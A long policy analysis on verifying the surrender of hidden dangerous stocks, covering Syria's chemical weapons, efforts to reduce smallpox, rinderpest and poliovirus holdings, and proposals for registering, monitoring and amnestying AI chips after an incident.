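A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each insider had a 1% chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others, a secret shared by 20 people would have an 18% chance of getting out that year. With 100 people, the chance would be 63%. Fetter and Garwin count this as a benefit of tags, since untagged weapons need special handling and more people would have to know about them. In a police state, though, the chance that any one person talks may be far below 1%.

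Syria's weapons experts talked to inspectors after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) reports that these interviews further supported its conclusion that the old government had not declared its whole programme. In August 2025, according to the same report, experts from the programme revealed a location that held undeclared items. The OPCW and the new government postponed a visit because they could not guarantee the team's safety, and the OPCW asked Syria to protect the items where they were. The inspectors visited the location after Syria sent the necessary security information on 4 January 2026.

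Larger finds followed in May, when inspectors reached several undeclared places and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to Karabacak and Demir's *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (2026). By October, 42 munitions had been destroyed, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* dates their destruction to August. Informants were only partly responsible for these results, because the new government also opened sites and, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

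A verifier that can't wait for a government to fall has to give insiders a reason to talk sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it offers 100,000 for information that leads to a hidden store, and an informant thinks there is a 60% chance that inspectors will find it. The offer is worth 60,000 on average. If the informant also sees a 5% chance of exposure, and would need 2 million to accept being exposed, the risk is equivalent to losing 100,000, so they stay silent. In this example, better protection helps more than a larger reward, because doubling the reward would leave them 20,000 better off by talking, while cutting the risk of exposure to 1% would leave them 40,000 better off. For someone whose family is still in the country, the harm from exposure could easily outweigh any reward.

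Hussein Kamel's defection led Iraq to hand over the documents from the chicken farm. He returned home in 1996, and gunmen killed him within days. Forden calls it politically unacceptable for an inspection to depend on anything as unpredictable as his defection. Rewards and protection can make defections more likely, but inspectorates cannot control when they happen.

Syria has detained 18 people it links to the old programme, including former experts from its weapons research centre. An expert who knows of another store may now stay silent for fear of prosecution. But victims have a strong claim to see the detainees tried, and Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff that peace would stay fragile without accountability. The OPCW protects witnesses' identities when it passes evidence to the UN body that prepares criminal cases. This helps people who fear revenge more than people who fear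 their own trial. The verifier may need to negotiate immunity for the latter.

Armed groups may also compete with the verifier for dangerous materials. In *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (Military Times, 2026), Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, said that former officials with access to materials could profit by selling them to groups such as Hezbollah or Islamic State.

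Rewards also attract people who make up information. The best-known case is an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The US Secretary of State presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Searchers found no such laboratories after the invasion, and in 2011 the defector publicly admitted that he had made the story up.

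Paying informants only when inspectors find something removes the financial reason to invent a store, but not the political one. A second informant helps a great deal if they are independent of the first. Suppose inspectors give a site a 2% chance of holding weapons, and an informant is ten times as likely to name the site if it holds weapons as if it doesn't. One report raises the chance to about 17%, and two independent reports raise it to about 67%. If the second informant only heard the story from the first, the chance should stay at about 17%.

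### What an empty search is worth

Suppose inspectors acting on a report think there is a 20% chance that a store exists, and that their search has a 70% chance of finding it if it does. If they find nothing, the chance that it exists drops to about 7% (0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8)).

The 20% is a guess, but everyone can see that it is, and a sceptical government can substitute its own figure. The 70% looks more like a measurement and usually isn't one. It makes a large difference to the result:

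| Chance that the search finds an existing store | Chance that a store exists after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 70% | 7% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 10% | 18% |

Since nobody can prove that something is absent, Carlson (2018), in *Verifying the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons and Providing Assurance against Breakout*, suggests that inspectors work out what signs a hidden store or plant would produce, then look for them using methods that would very probably detect them. A secret factory or hidden data centre needs electricity, deliveries and staff. If inspectors have a 33% chance of noticing each of these, they have a 70% chance of noticing at least one, provided the chances are independent. The true figure is likely to be lower, because a holder careful enough to disguise the power supply has probably disguised the deliveries as well.

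Searching again may not help either. If every store has a 70% chance of being found in each search, three empty searches reduce the 20% to less than 1%. But the 70% could instead mean that inspectors always find seven stores out of ten and can never find the other three, perhaps because those are on military bases they can't enter. The first empty search then reduces the 20% to 7%, and the next two don't reduce it further. In Syria, many of the places inspectors have visited since March 2025 were closed to them under Assad, so more searches of the open sites would not have found what was in the closed ones.

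Inspectors could test their detection rate by having colleagues hide dummy stores. If they found 14 out of 20, the estimated rate would be 70%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. That range would put the remaining chance of a real store between 3% and 12%. The colleagues would also have to hide the dummies as well as a government could with years to prepare and control over who enters the site.

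## Giving up things that can be copied: the record of virus stocks

Seals, tags and searches all rely on a missile or a drum being in only one place at a time. But a laboratory can grow one virus sample into many, divide them among several freezers and leave some unlabelled. Even so, over the past fifty years health and veterinary officials have reduced the number of laboratories holding the viruses that cause smallpox, rinderpest and polio, without a full inventory of any of the three.

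### Why a virus has no material balance

A material balance works for uranium because a plant can't produce more than its raw material allows. Growing a virus has no comparable limit. Suppose a laboratory's records show ten vials, and it hands over ten. The balance closes even if a researcher grew another batch from one of those vials years ago and put it in a colleague's freezer, because none of the recorded vials is missing.

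A missing vial would be almost as uninformative. If the laboratory hands over nine of ten vials, someone may have stolen the tenth, but more likely someone used or broke it.

Officials therefore counted laboratories instead of vials. The number of laboratories holding the virus is a reasonable measure of the risk of an accident, since each one that gives up its whole stock is one fewer place from which the virus could escape. But it is a poor guide to whether someone could still use the virus deliberately, which takes only one surviving copy.

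### Smallpox: from 75 laboratories to two

By 1975 the World Health Organization (WHO) had nearly eradicated smallpox, but it did not know how many laboratories kept the virus. It wrote to governments and to the directors of 823 laboratories, and searched the medical literature for papers by anyone who had worked with the virus. According to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in WHO's history of the campaign, 176 of 181 national authorities replied. The final count was 75 laboratories, including one in Beijing, although China had not answered the letter.

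Most of these laboratories kept the virus for routine comparison with samples from suspected cases. When WHO asked them to destroy their stocks or transfer them to a designated centre in Atlanta or Moscow, 57 agreed. WHO largely accepted their word that they had done so. Third World Network, an advocacy group, found that the available WHO records do not distinguish the countries that destroyed their virus from those that transferred it. An outsider therefore can't use those records to match each transfer against what the centres received.

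The number of laboratories with the virus fell to 18 by the end of 1977 and seven by the end of 1979. An accident in 1978 contributed to the decline. Months after the last natural case, smallpox infected two people in an outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England. By the end of 1979, five of the eight European laboratories that still had the virus had given it up.

South Africa was the last country outside the two centres to give up its stock. Its government was politically isolated and worried that it could not diagnose a suspected case without its own samples. Scientists supplied fragments of the virus's DNA that could not reproduce, and South Africa destroyed its virus in December 1983 in front of a member of WHO's expert committee.

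That left stocks only in Atlanta and Moscow. In 1996 WHO's member states decided to destroy the remaining virus in June 1999, but they later postponed this. WHO describes the stocks at the two designated laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, as temporarily retained for essential research. The worldwide surrender has therefore become a restriction on two holders, whose laboratories WHO inspects.

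The survey missed some stocks. Several virologists told WHO in good faith that they had no smallpox virus, then found some. In 1979, forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania. Some material was outside laboratories. Healers in northern China had kept infectious material in sealed jars with honey to inoculate people, and these inoculations apparently caused outbreaks years after the last reported cases there. WHO did not hear about the outbreaks until 1984. A laboratory in Moscow probably had smallpox virus mixed into its stocks of monkeypox virus, where no label would have revealed it.

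With so many laboratories, at least one will probably make a mistake, even if all of them are very careful. If each of the 823 had a one in a thousand chance of overlooking a vial, the chance that at least one did would be 56%.

### The vials in Bethesda

On 1 July 2014, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was clearing a cold storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, Maryland. The FDA was moving its staff elsewhere. He found 12 cardboard boxes that weren't his. They contained 327 vials, six of them labelled as smallpox virus. Two of those contained live virus, according to Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH*.

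FDA (2016) could not establish who had made the vials or when they had arrived. Their labels dated from about 1946 to 1964, before the building went up in 1968. The FDA took over the laboratories from the National Institutes of Health in 1972. The scientist had shared the room since 1992 and remembered that it already contained items then.

Vials of smallpox virus turned up in an ordinary cold room in the United States more than thirty years after eradication, even though the country had one of the two official repositories. They came to light because someone had to empty the room. There is no sign that anyone had lied about them. Threatening prosecution, offering an amnesty or paying informants would not have uncovered them, because these methods work only on people who know they have something to declare.

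The FDA had not made a complete inventory when WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, or when new American rules on dangerous pathogens took effect in 2003. Scientists had left without disposing of their samples or passing them on, and nobody was responsible for the whole of the shared room. After the discovery, the FDA searched all its storage areas, including those where it expected to find nothing. It now requires each storage unit to have one person in charge, and departing scientists must destroy their dangerous samples or transfer them to a named colleague. The rule for departing scientists is sensible because the person who knows what is in a box is asked about it before leaving.

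Investigators could not confidently identify another nine vials from their labels, so they sent these to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta along with the smallpox vials. Staff there destroyed them all in February 2015 while WHO officials watched. This confirmed that those vials were gone, but their discovery also made it seem more likely that other old freezers contained something similar.

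### Rinderpest: asking again every year

Rinderpest was a cattle disease that could kill more than 90% of a susceptible herd. In 2011 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) declared it eradicated. *Rinderpest Virus Sequestration and Use in Posteradication Era* (Fournié, Beauvais and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 150 countries, which found 44 laboratories in 35 of them that still held the virus, some only in weakened form. WOAH's members agreed that any of these laboratories without approved high-containment facilities should destroy or transfer their material.

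Progress was slower with rinderpest than with smallpox. *Identifying and Reducing Remaining Stocks of Rinderpest Virus* (Hamilton, Visser and colleagues, 2015) still described the number of holders as "unacceptably high". In 2013 WOAH began asking holders each year about their stocks, and by 2021 it knew of 14 institutes in 12 countries that held the virus.

In *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication*, Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022) checked that list by searching 21 databases for rinderpest research published since 2011. They found no institutes unknown to WOAH that were working with the virus. This is fairly good evidence that nobody was openly doing research with an undeclared stock, but a literature search can't detect a forgotten vial that nobody is using for research.

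The researchers also interviewed staff at 11 of the 14 institutes. Several directors knew they had rinderpest material in storage but not exactly what it was. One approved facility had found rinderpest in a sample of a related virus that infects sheep and goats. The contamination probably happened in the late 1990s, when the institute was working with both viruses. An inspector comparing labels with an inventory would have missed it. The facility destroyed the contaminated samples.

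Two institutes without approval had no plans to destroy or transfer their stocks. By May 2025, the number of institutions holding stocks had fallen to twelve, eight of them approved, according to WOAH. WOAH's *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material to Maintain Global Freedom* (2026), a draft resolution for that year's assembly, would renew the approval of eight facilities for three years. It classes everything except vaccines and the material for making them as non-essential and requires its destruction. The facilities have to share an up-to-date inventory and pay for their own inspections and audits.

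### Poliovirus: certifying the remaining holders

Wild polio still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and manufacturers need the virus to make vaccine. But two of the three wild types have been eradicated, and countries are supposed to survey their laboratories, decide which ones need to keep poliovirus, and have those laboratories certified against a WHO standard. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO, tracks their progress.

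In early August 2026, 70 facilities in 20 countries planned to keep poliovirus, and ten of those facilities had full containment certificates, according to GPEI's *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2026). Certification has sped up, since only three facilities had full certificates the previous November. But every facility was supposed to have one by the end of 2026, and GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2026) had already warned that this was unlikely.

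The summary report gives 102 facilities in 2018 and 71 in October 2025. *Progress Toward Poliovirus Containment Implementation*, an earlier report covering 2018–2019, gives about 100 for 2016, 81 for 2018 and 74 for August 2019. If the earlier figures are right, most of the reduction had happened by 2019, and the number has barely changed since. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier figures cover only one type of the virus.

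The early fall came partly because some managers decided that certification was too much trouble and stopped working with the virus. Over the same period, some regions reported more laboratories holding it, because earlier surveys had missed some. A rising count can therefore reflect better reporting, and a verifier who treats every increase as a failure gives countries a reason not to look for laboratories they missed.

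Certification also depends on each holder's own government. The 2017–2018 edition of *Progress Toward Poliovirus Containment Implementation* reported that many countries had no law allowing their national authority to enforce the standard. In November 2025, none of China's seven facilities had even the first-stage certificate, and Romania had no national authority. The commission that oversees certification was deeply concerned about the lack of information from the United States, which had 22 facilities. *Navigating change*, a 2026 article on the American programme, describes the programme's survey and oversight as "independent from WHO". The American facilities may be safe, but that is harder for other countries to check.

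| Virus | Early count | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 75 laboratories (1975) | 2 (since the end of 1983) |
| Rinderpest | 44 laboratories (2011) | 12 institutions, 8 of them approved (May 2025) |
| Poliovirus | About 100 facilities planning to keep it (2016) | 70, of which 10 have full certificates (August 2026) |

Stocks of smallpox virus probably fell fastest because so few laboratories needed them. Smallpox vaccine is made from a different virus, whereas making rinderpest and polio vaccines requires the virus that causes the disease or a weakened strain of it.

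### What takes the place of a count

Limiting the virus to a few approved holders works rather like tagging missiles. The scientist in Bethesda did not need to know how much smallpox virus existed to realise that a vial in his cold room was in the wrong place. The drawback is that governments that have given up the virus must trust the few that keep it.

Repeated surveys, like repeated searches, help most when the method changes. A director who has never heard of a vial can't report it, no matter how many letters they receive, and later surveys by letter may find even less as the people who remember the vial retire. A second survey should therefore include checking what is in the freezers.

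Virologists usually publish their work as a professional norm, so colleagues will notice if someone uses a virus that their institute is not supposed to have. Holders can also gain some credit by giving up their stocks. In 2025 WOAH gave certificates to France, for destroying all its rinderpest material except vaccines, and to India, for becoming an approved holder and starting to reduce its stock.

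Strict rules lead some managers to give up a virus but might lead others not to report it. Making the virus easy to transfer reduces that temptation. Approved rinderpest facilities have to accept material from other countries for storage or destruction, and FAO can help with the shipping.

A laboratory that declares it has no virus and then finds a vial years later also needs to be able to report it without disgrace. Some virologists who found smallpox virus late destroyed it privately, which removed the danger but left WHO with a less complete record. A better rule would excuse late finds only if the finder reports them before destroying anything. This standing promise would give laboratories little reason to wait, unlike a repeated tax amnesty, because a forgotten vial is worth almost nothing to them.

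Doctors and health officials can also watch for outbreaks. From 1980 to 1986, WHO received 131 reports of suspected smallpox, and none turned out to be smallpox. That was good evidence that the virus had not escaped and spread, but it couldn't show whether anyone still had it. The Bethesda vials already existed then, and no outbreak revealed them.

None of these methods would do much to detect a government that wanted to keep a virus as a weapon. It could deny having the virus in every survey, publish nothing about it and store it at a military site.

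### Keeping the sequence

Some scientists objected to destroying rinderpest samples because the genetic information in them would be lost. In 2015 FAO and WOAH began a "sequence and destroy" programme, in which laboratories record a sample's complete genetic sequence and then destroy the sample. The Pirbright Institute in Britain carried out the first project. In the earlier model of a holder's decision, a stored sequence lowers the value of keeping the vial, much as the DNA fragments did for South Africa.

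It also makes destruction less final. In 1987, *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* raised the possibility that scientists could, with considerable effort, rebuild smallpox virus from cloned DNA. WOAH now considers it possible to recreate rinderpest virus from its sequence "with relative ease", and presents this as an advantage if researchers need the live virus again. *Transboundary Animal Diseases*, a 2021 review, notes that the same technology that made destruction easier to accept may also have raised the risk of the disease returning.

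Destroying the vials is still worthwhile. It prevents accidental release from those stocks, and a thief who has only the sequence would also need a capable laboratory to make the virus. But verifying the destruction is no longer enough, because someone also has to monitor who could turn the sequence back into a virus.

Keeping the sequence in a controlled archive would reduce that risk but make the sequence less useful to a veterinary laboratory trying to trace a new outbreak. The rinderpest programme chose public databases. Anyone may already have downloaded those files, and deleting the originals would not remove the copies, as with leaked model weights.

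## Declaring, moving and monitoring AI chips after an incident

AI chips are much easier to account for than the other things an AI developer needs. A company that wants another chip has to buy it, and the chip then sits in one place, draws electricity and gives off heat. Training data and algorithms can be copied as files, and researchers take what they know to their next job.

The supply chain also depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China has a growing supply chain of its own, so records from these companies would cover most chips but not all.

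The high price of chips also makes them easier to trace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in 2025 at about $500,000. Few private individuals own that many, and companies that do will usually have invoices. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one H100.

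### Three tasks and a balance

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verification of an AI agreement into three tasks for inspectors: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding existing undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the third task to fail first. In the worst case, a government can cut the power to a monitored data centre or halt production at a factory, but it has to find an undeclared site before it can shut it down.

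If inspectors track every new chip, a hidden stock can't grow. It would also wear out, because AI chips typically last only a few years, unlike rifles or frozen virus samples.

Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, to draw up a rough balance:

| Part of the balance | Millions of chips |
|---|---|
| World stock of leading AI chips | 20.2 |
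| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China without a named owner | 1.12 |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 |

That leaves about 4.5 million chips without a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They reached that figure by judgement rather than subtraction, and elsewhere they give a range from hundreds of thousands to millions.

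The paper calls these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. An inspector has to know which unit a balance uses, because a newer chip can count as two or more H100-equivalents. Comparing a count of physical chips with a total in H100-equivalents would make a great many chips seem to be missing.

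As with uranium, a small error in a large total can outweigh the amount inspectors are looking for. If the estimate of the world's chip stock is wrong by 5%, the error is about a million, as large as the unexplained remainder. The published balance also doesn't account for chips that have failed or been scrapped. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip counts as working until someone certifies its destruction, so a holder can't account for missing chips just by saying they broke.

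An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. For most of the rest, public evidence includes at most the owner's name. A government can demand addresses from a company it knows about, and a large company would probably provide them, because it would find it very difficult to hide a data centre from its own staff, suppliers and auditors.

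### Finding a data centre from outside

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a facility with 100 has no distinctive external features.

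Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. At ten sites a day, inspection teams would need about four and a half months to visit 1,325 sites and more than eight years to visit 30,000. Neither count includes buildings that nobody has labelled as data centres.

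If nobody deliberately hides them, inspectors can probably find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. The evidence for that limit is thin and comes mainly from one open study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence that small data centres are hard to find, since a program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. Intelligence agencies may also do better than public researchers. Scher and colleagues likewise think that these agencies can probably locate sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but say it is unclear whether they can locate sites with 1,000.

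If the owner is trying to hide the facility, the limit is much higher and less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They also describe active concealment as under-investigated, so inspectors should not treat 100,000 as a safe upper limit. A million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents would be enough for ten facilities of 100,000.

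### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which has created a black market. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power.

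Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One starts with diversion, meaning chips that leave legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe cases involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000.

The other method starts with resale inside China. Epoch AI multiplied an estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass the market. This gave a median estimate of 700,000.

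The diversion estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Suppose, as a simplification, that 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, which roughly reproduces Epoch AI's median for that route.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% (Epoch AI's median) | 520,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 |

Epoch AI gives the detection rate as 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note. The 25% figure draws on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. The rate is arguably higher for chips than for drugs, since catching a repeat smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments. But two cases make up almost 90% of the known diversion, so one more discovery of that size would change the estimate considerably.

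The two routes gave similar answers, which is reassuring, but they are not fully independent. Some cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the chips that reporters saw on sale may have come from the largest diversion case. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates, which makes the combined range narrower than either estimate's own range. The combined range is too narrow if both estimates share an error. Serial numbers in both sets of evidence would have allowed a capture–recapture estimate, but the published evidence consists mostly of totals.

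One of the two large cases shows how hard it is to interpret a gap between imported and catalogued chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, are unaccounted for. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

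### From declaration to challenge inspection

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. They did not design it as a response to an incident, but a government that wanted to bring chips under control after one would need to take much the same steps.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster would have to declare them. A register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available and how they are connected. States would update it every 90 days. Officials would compare the declarations with sales records from manufacturers and distributors. At the same time, inspectors at the biggest sites would stop chips from leaving before they had been counted.

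The largest clusters have the earliest deadlines. The treaty would prohibit training a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than it took to train some leading models in 2025.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach the training limit | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
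| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines closely follow the training times, which seems sensible, but they give the owner of a small cluster months to decide whether to hide it. The plan is also inconsistent, because the treaty text gives states 120 days to consolidate every cluster above 16, while the appendix allows two years for the smallest, which seems more realistic. Even the early deadlines depend on authorities having monitored clusters of more than 1,000 before the treaty took effect, and a government surprised by an incident might not have done so.

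Next, clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to monitored sites. Most data centres with more than 10,000 could stay where they are, with added cameras and security. Owners would keep ownership of any chips moved and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. States would give 14 days' notice of any transfer, and inspectors could travel with the chips. Some monitored sites would first need more space and power, so moving the chips could take much longer than finding them.

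Once the chips are in place, inspectors have to check how they are used. Training a model on many chips usually requires much faster connections between them than running a finished model does, so slower cables can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors can also measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether they get the same results. If none of this gives enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

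Switching off the chips is the most dependable of these measures. Limits on training would help little if the incident involved an existing model, since running it might be the danger. Scher and colleagues admit that it is unclear how well inspectors could monitor the running of models.

The plan uses challenge inspections, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, for suspected undeclared sites. Governments might be as reluctant to request them over chips as they have been over chemical weapons. An inspection is more likely to succeed at a large data centre than at a chemical store. At eight chips to a server, 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers, and even if someone removed them all before inspectors arrived, the power and cooling equipment would still need explaining.

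### Six ways to check, half of them unbuilt

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Together, the layers would check whether a holder's declarations about its computing are correct and complete.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip keeps a record of what it does | Basic versions exist, but strong ones need more research and perhaps new chips |
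| Taps on the network | A device compares the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs development, though some versions could fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare total computing with the declared jobs | Needs development and small trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Mostly ready, with unclear effectiveness |
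| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Mostly ready, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants and intercepted communications | Already exists, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that any one of these, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. The methods that rely on people could start soon after an incident, but they are not completely independent of each other, because whistleblowing and interviews depend on the same employees, who may be loyal to their employer or afraid of their government.

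The sensors would produce something like a material balance for computing, and it would have the same problem with measurement error. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, for a total of 300,000 chip-days. If inspectors can match 290,000 chip-days to declared jobs, the remaining 10,000 are 3% of the total but would supply about 86% of a prohibited training run. Sensors accurate to within 3% would therefore miss most of a violation at a site of this size.

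Scher and colleagues cite estimates that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could resist secret cheating by a state. Less secure versions might take only months. Making new chips with the more secure features, or adding them to existing chips, would take more time. For the first few years after an incident, inspectors would therefore have to rely on physical access, human sources and switching chips off.

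Scher and colleagues accept this and start with inspectors inside the data centres. Baker and colleagues put more emphasis on methods that reveal little about a company's models or customers. Holders are more likely to accept these methods, but nobody has fully built them. The owner of a 100-chip cluster would have to register it under Scher and colleagues' treaty, but the cluster is too small for Baker and colleagues' six layers to cover, so whoever enforced the treaty would need domestic police and sales records to find it.

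### Would an amnesty bring out smuggled chips?

There is no well-known amnesty for AI chips, so the gun schemes are the closest comparison. Judging by them, a chip amnesty would work well for lawful owners of small clusters, such as universities and start-ups. Their purchases are recorded in invoices, and they would lose little if they could keep using their chips remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest offering to buy chips outright, or subsidising electricity for owners who move them to a monitored site. They expect such programmes to help most with clusters of about 16 to 100 chips.

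Smuggled chips are a harder case. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so a buyer there presumably has little to fear from the police. The expected penalty in the earlier model of a holder's decision is then close to zero, so the government would have to pay holders what the chips are worth to them.

In the largest diversion case, the manufacturer's price was about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, buying back all 660,000 would cost about $12 billion. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which would raise the cost to $18–23 billion, although older chips have presumably lost value since. Smugglers could also buy new chips to sell to the programme, much as people could have bought cheap guns to resell to Baltimore's police. A buyback would therefore need working controls on new chips first.

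A threat of prosecution would have more effect on the people who move the chips than on the buyers. *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, from Asianet Newsable, reports that American prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals in November 2025 with smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia, and charged three people in March 2026 over billions of dollars' worth of chips. American courts can reach employees of American companies, and brokers who travel to countries that extradite suspects, but they have little power over a buyer who stays in China.

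Immunity for the first broker to confess might work, because a smuggling chain involves several people who know about each other and keep records. But it would produce information rather than chips, since a broker in Singapore can say who bought a shipment but can't make the buyer return it.

The Chinese government could change these incentives by making it a crime to hold undeclared chips, as it might under a treaty. It would then be collecting chips that its own companies had bought despite American restrictions. It would want assurance that the United States was also bringing its much larger stock under control, and it might prefer moving the smuggled chips to monitored Chinese sites to sending them back.

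In May 2026, the US Senate passed a chip-smuggling bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A $100 million fine could bring a whistleblower between $10 million and $30 million, enough to outweigh a considerable risk. The bill would also protect whistleblowers' identities and jobs, but people who took part in the smuggling might still stay silent unless prosecutors promised them immunity.

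### How many missing chips are too many?

Even a very high surrender rate can leave enough chips for a prohibited training run. If holders gave up 99% of the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the remaining 6,600 could reach the treaty's training limit in less than two days if someone had gathered them in one well-connected cluster. If hundreds of owners each had ten, none of them could reach that limit in a reasonable time. The size of the largest hidden cluster therefore matters more than the number of missing chips.

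The number of chips that can safely go unaccounted for also shrinks over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as developers find better methods. If a model needs a cluster of 10,000 chips today, an equally capable one would need about 3,300 next year, 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. At that rate, a violation that today requires a cluster large enough for satellites to detect would, within a year or two, require one too small for them to detect reliably.

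If a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for and, pessimistically, all the ones inspectors miss are in one cluster, inspectors would have to find more than 99% to leave fewer than 10,000. Three years later, they would have to find more than 99.96% to leave fewer than 370. Few, if any, inspectorates have found that large a share of anything people wanted to hide.

Progress may also come in jumps. The same research estimates that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing. To slow progress, Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes training more efficient. That would help inspectors, but it would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and it would be hard to verify because people can copy ideas. Defences against dangerous AI may also improve as the necessary computing falls, so the same capability might do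 less harm later, but nobody should rely on that.

### American law in December 2026

By early December 2026, the United States was close to requiring location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it 42–0 in March. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet voted on the final bill.

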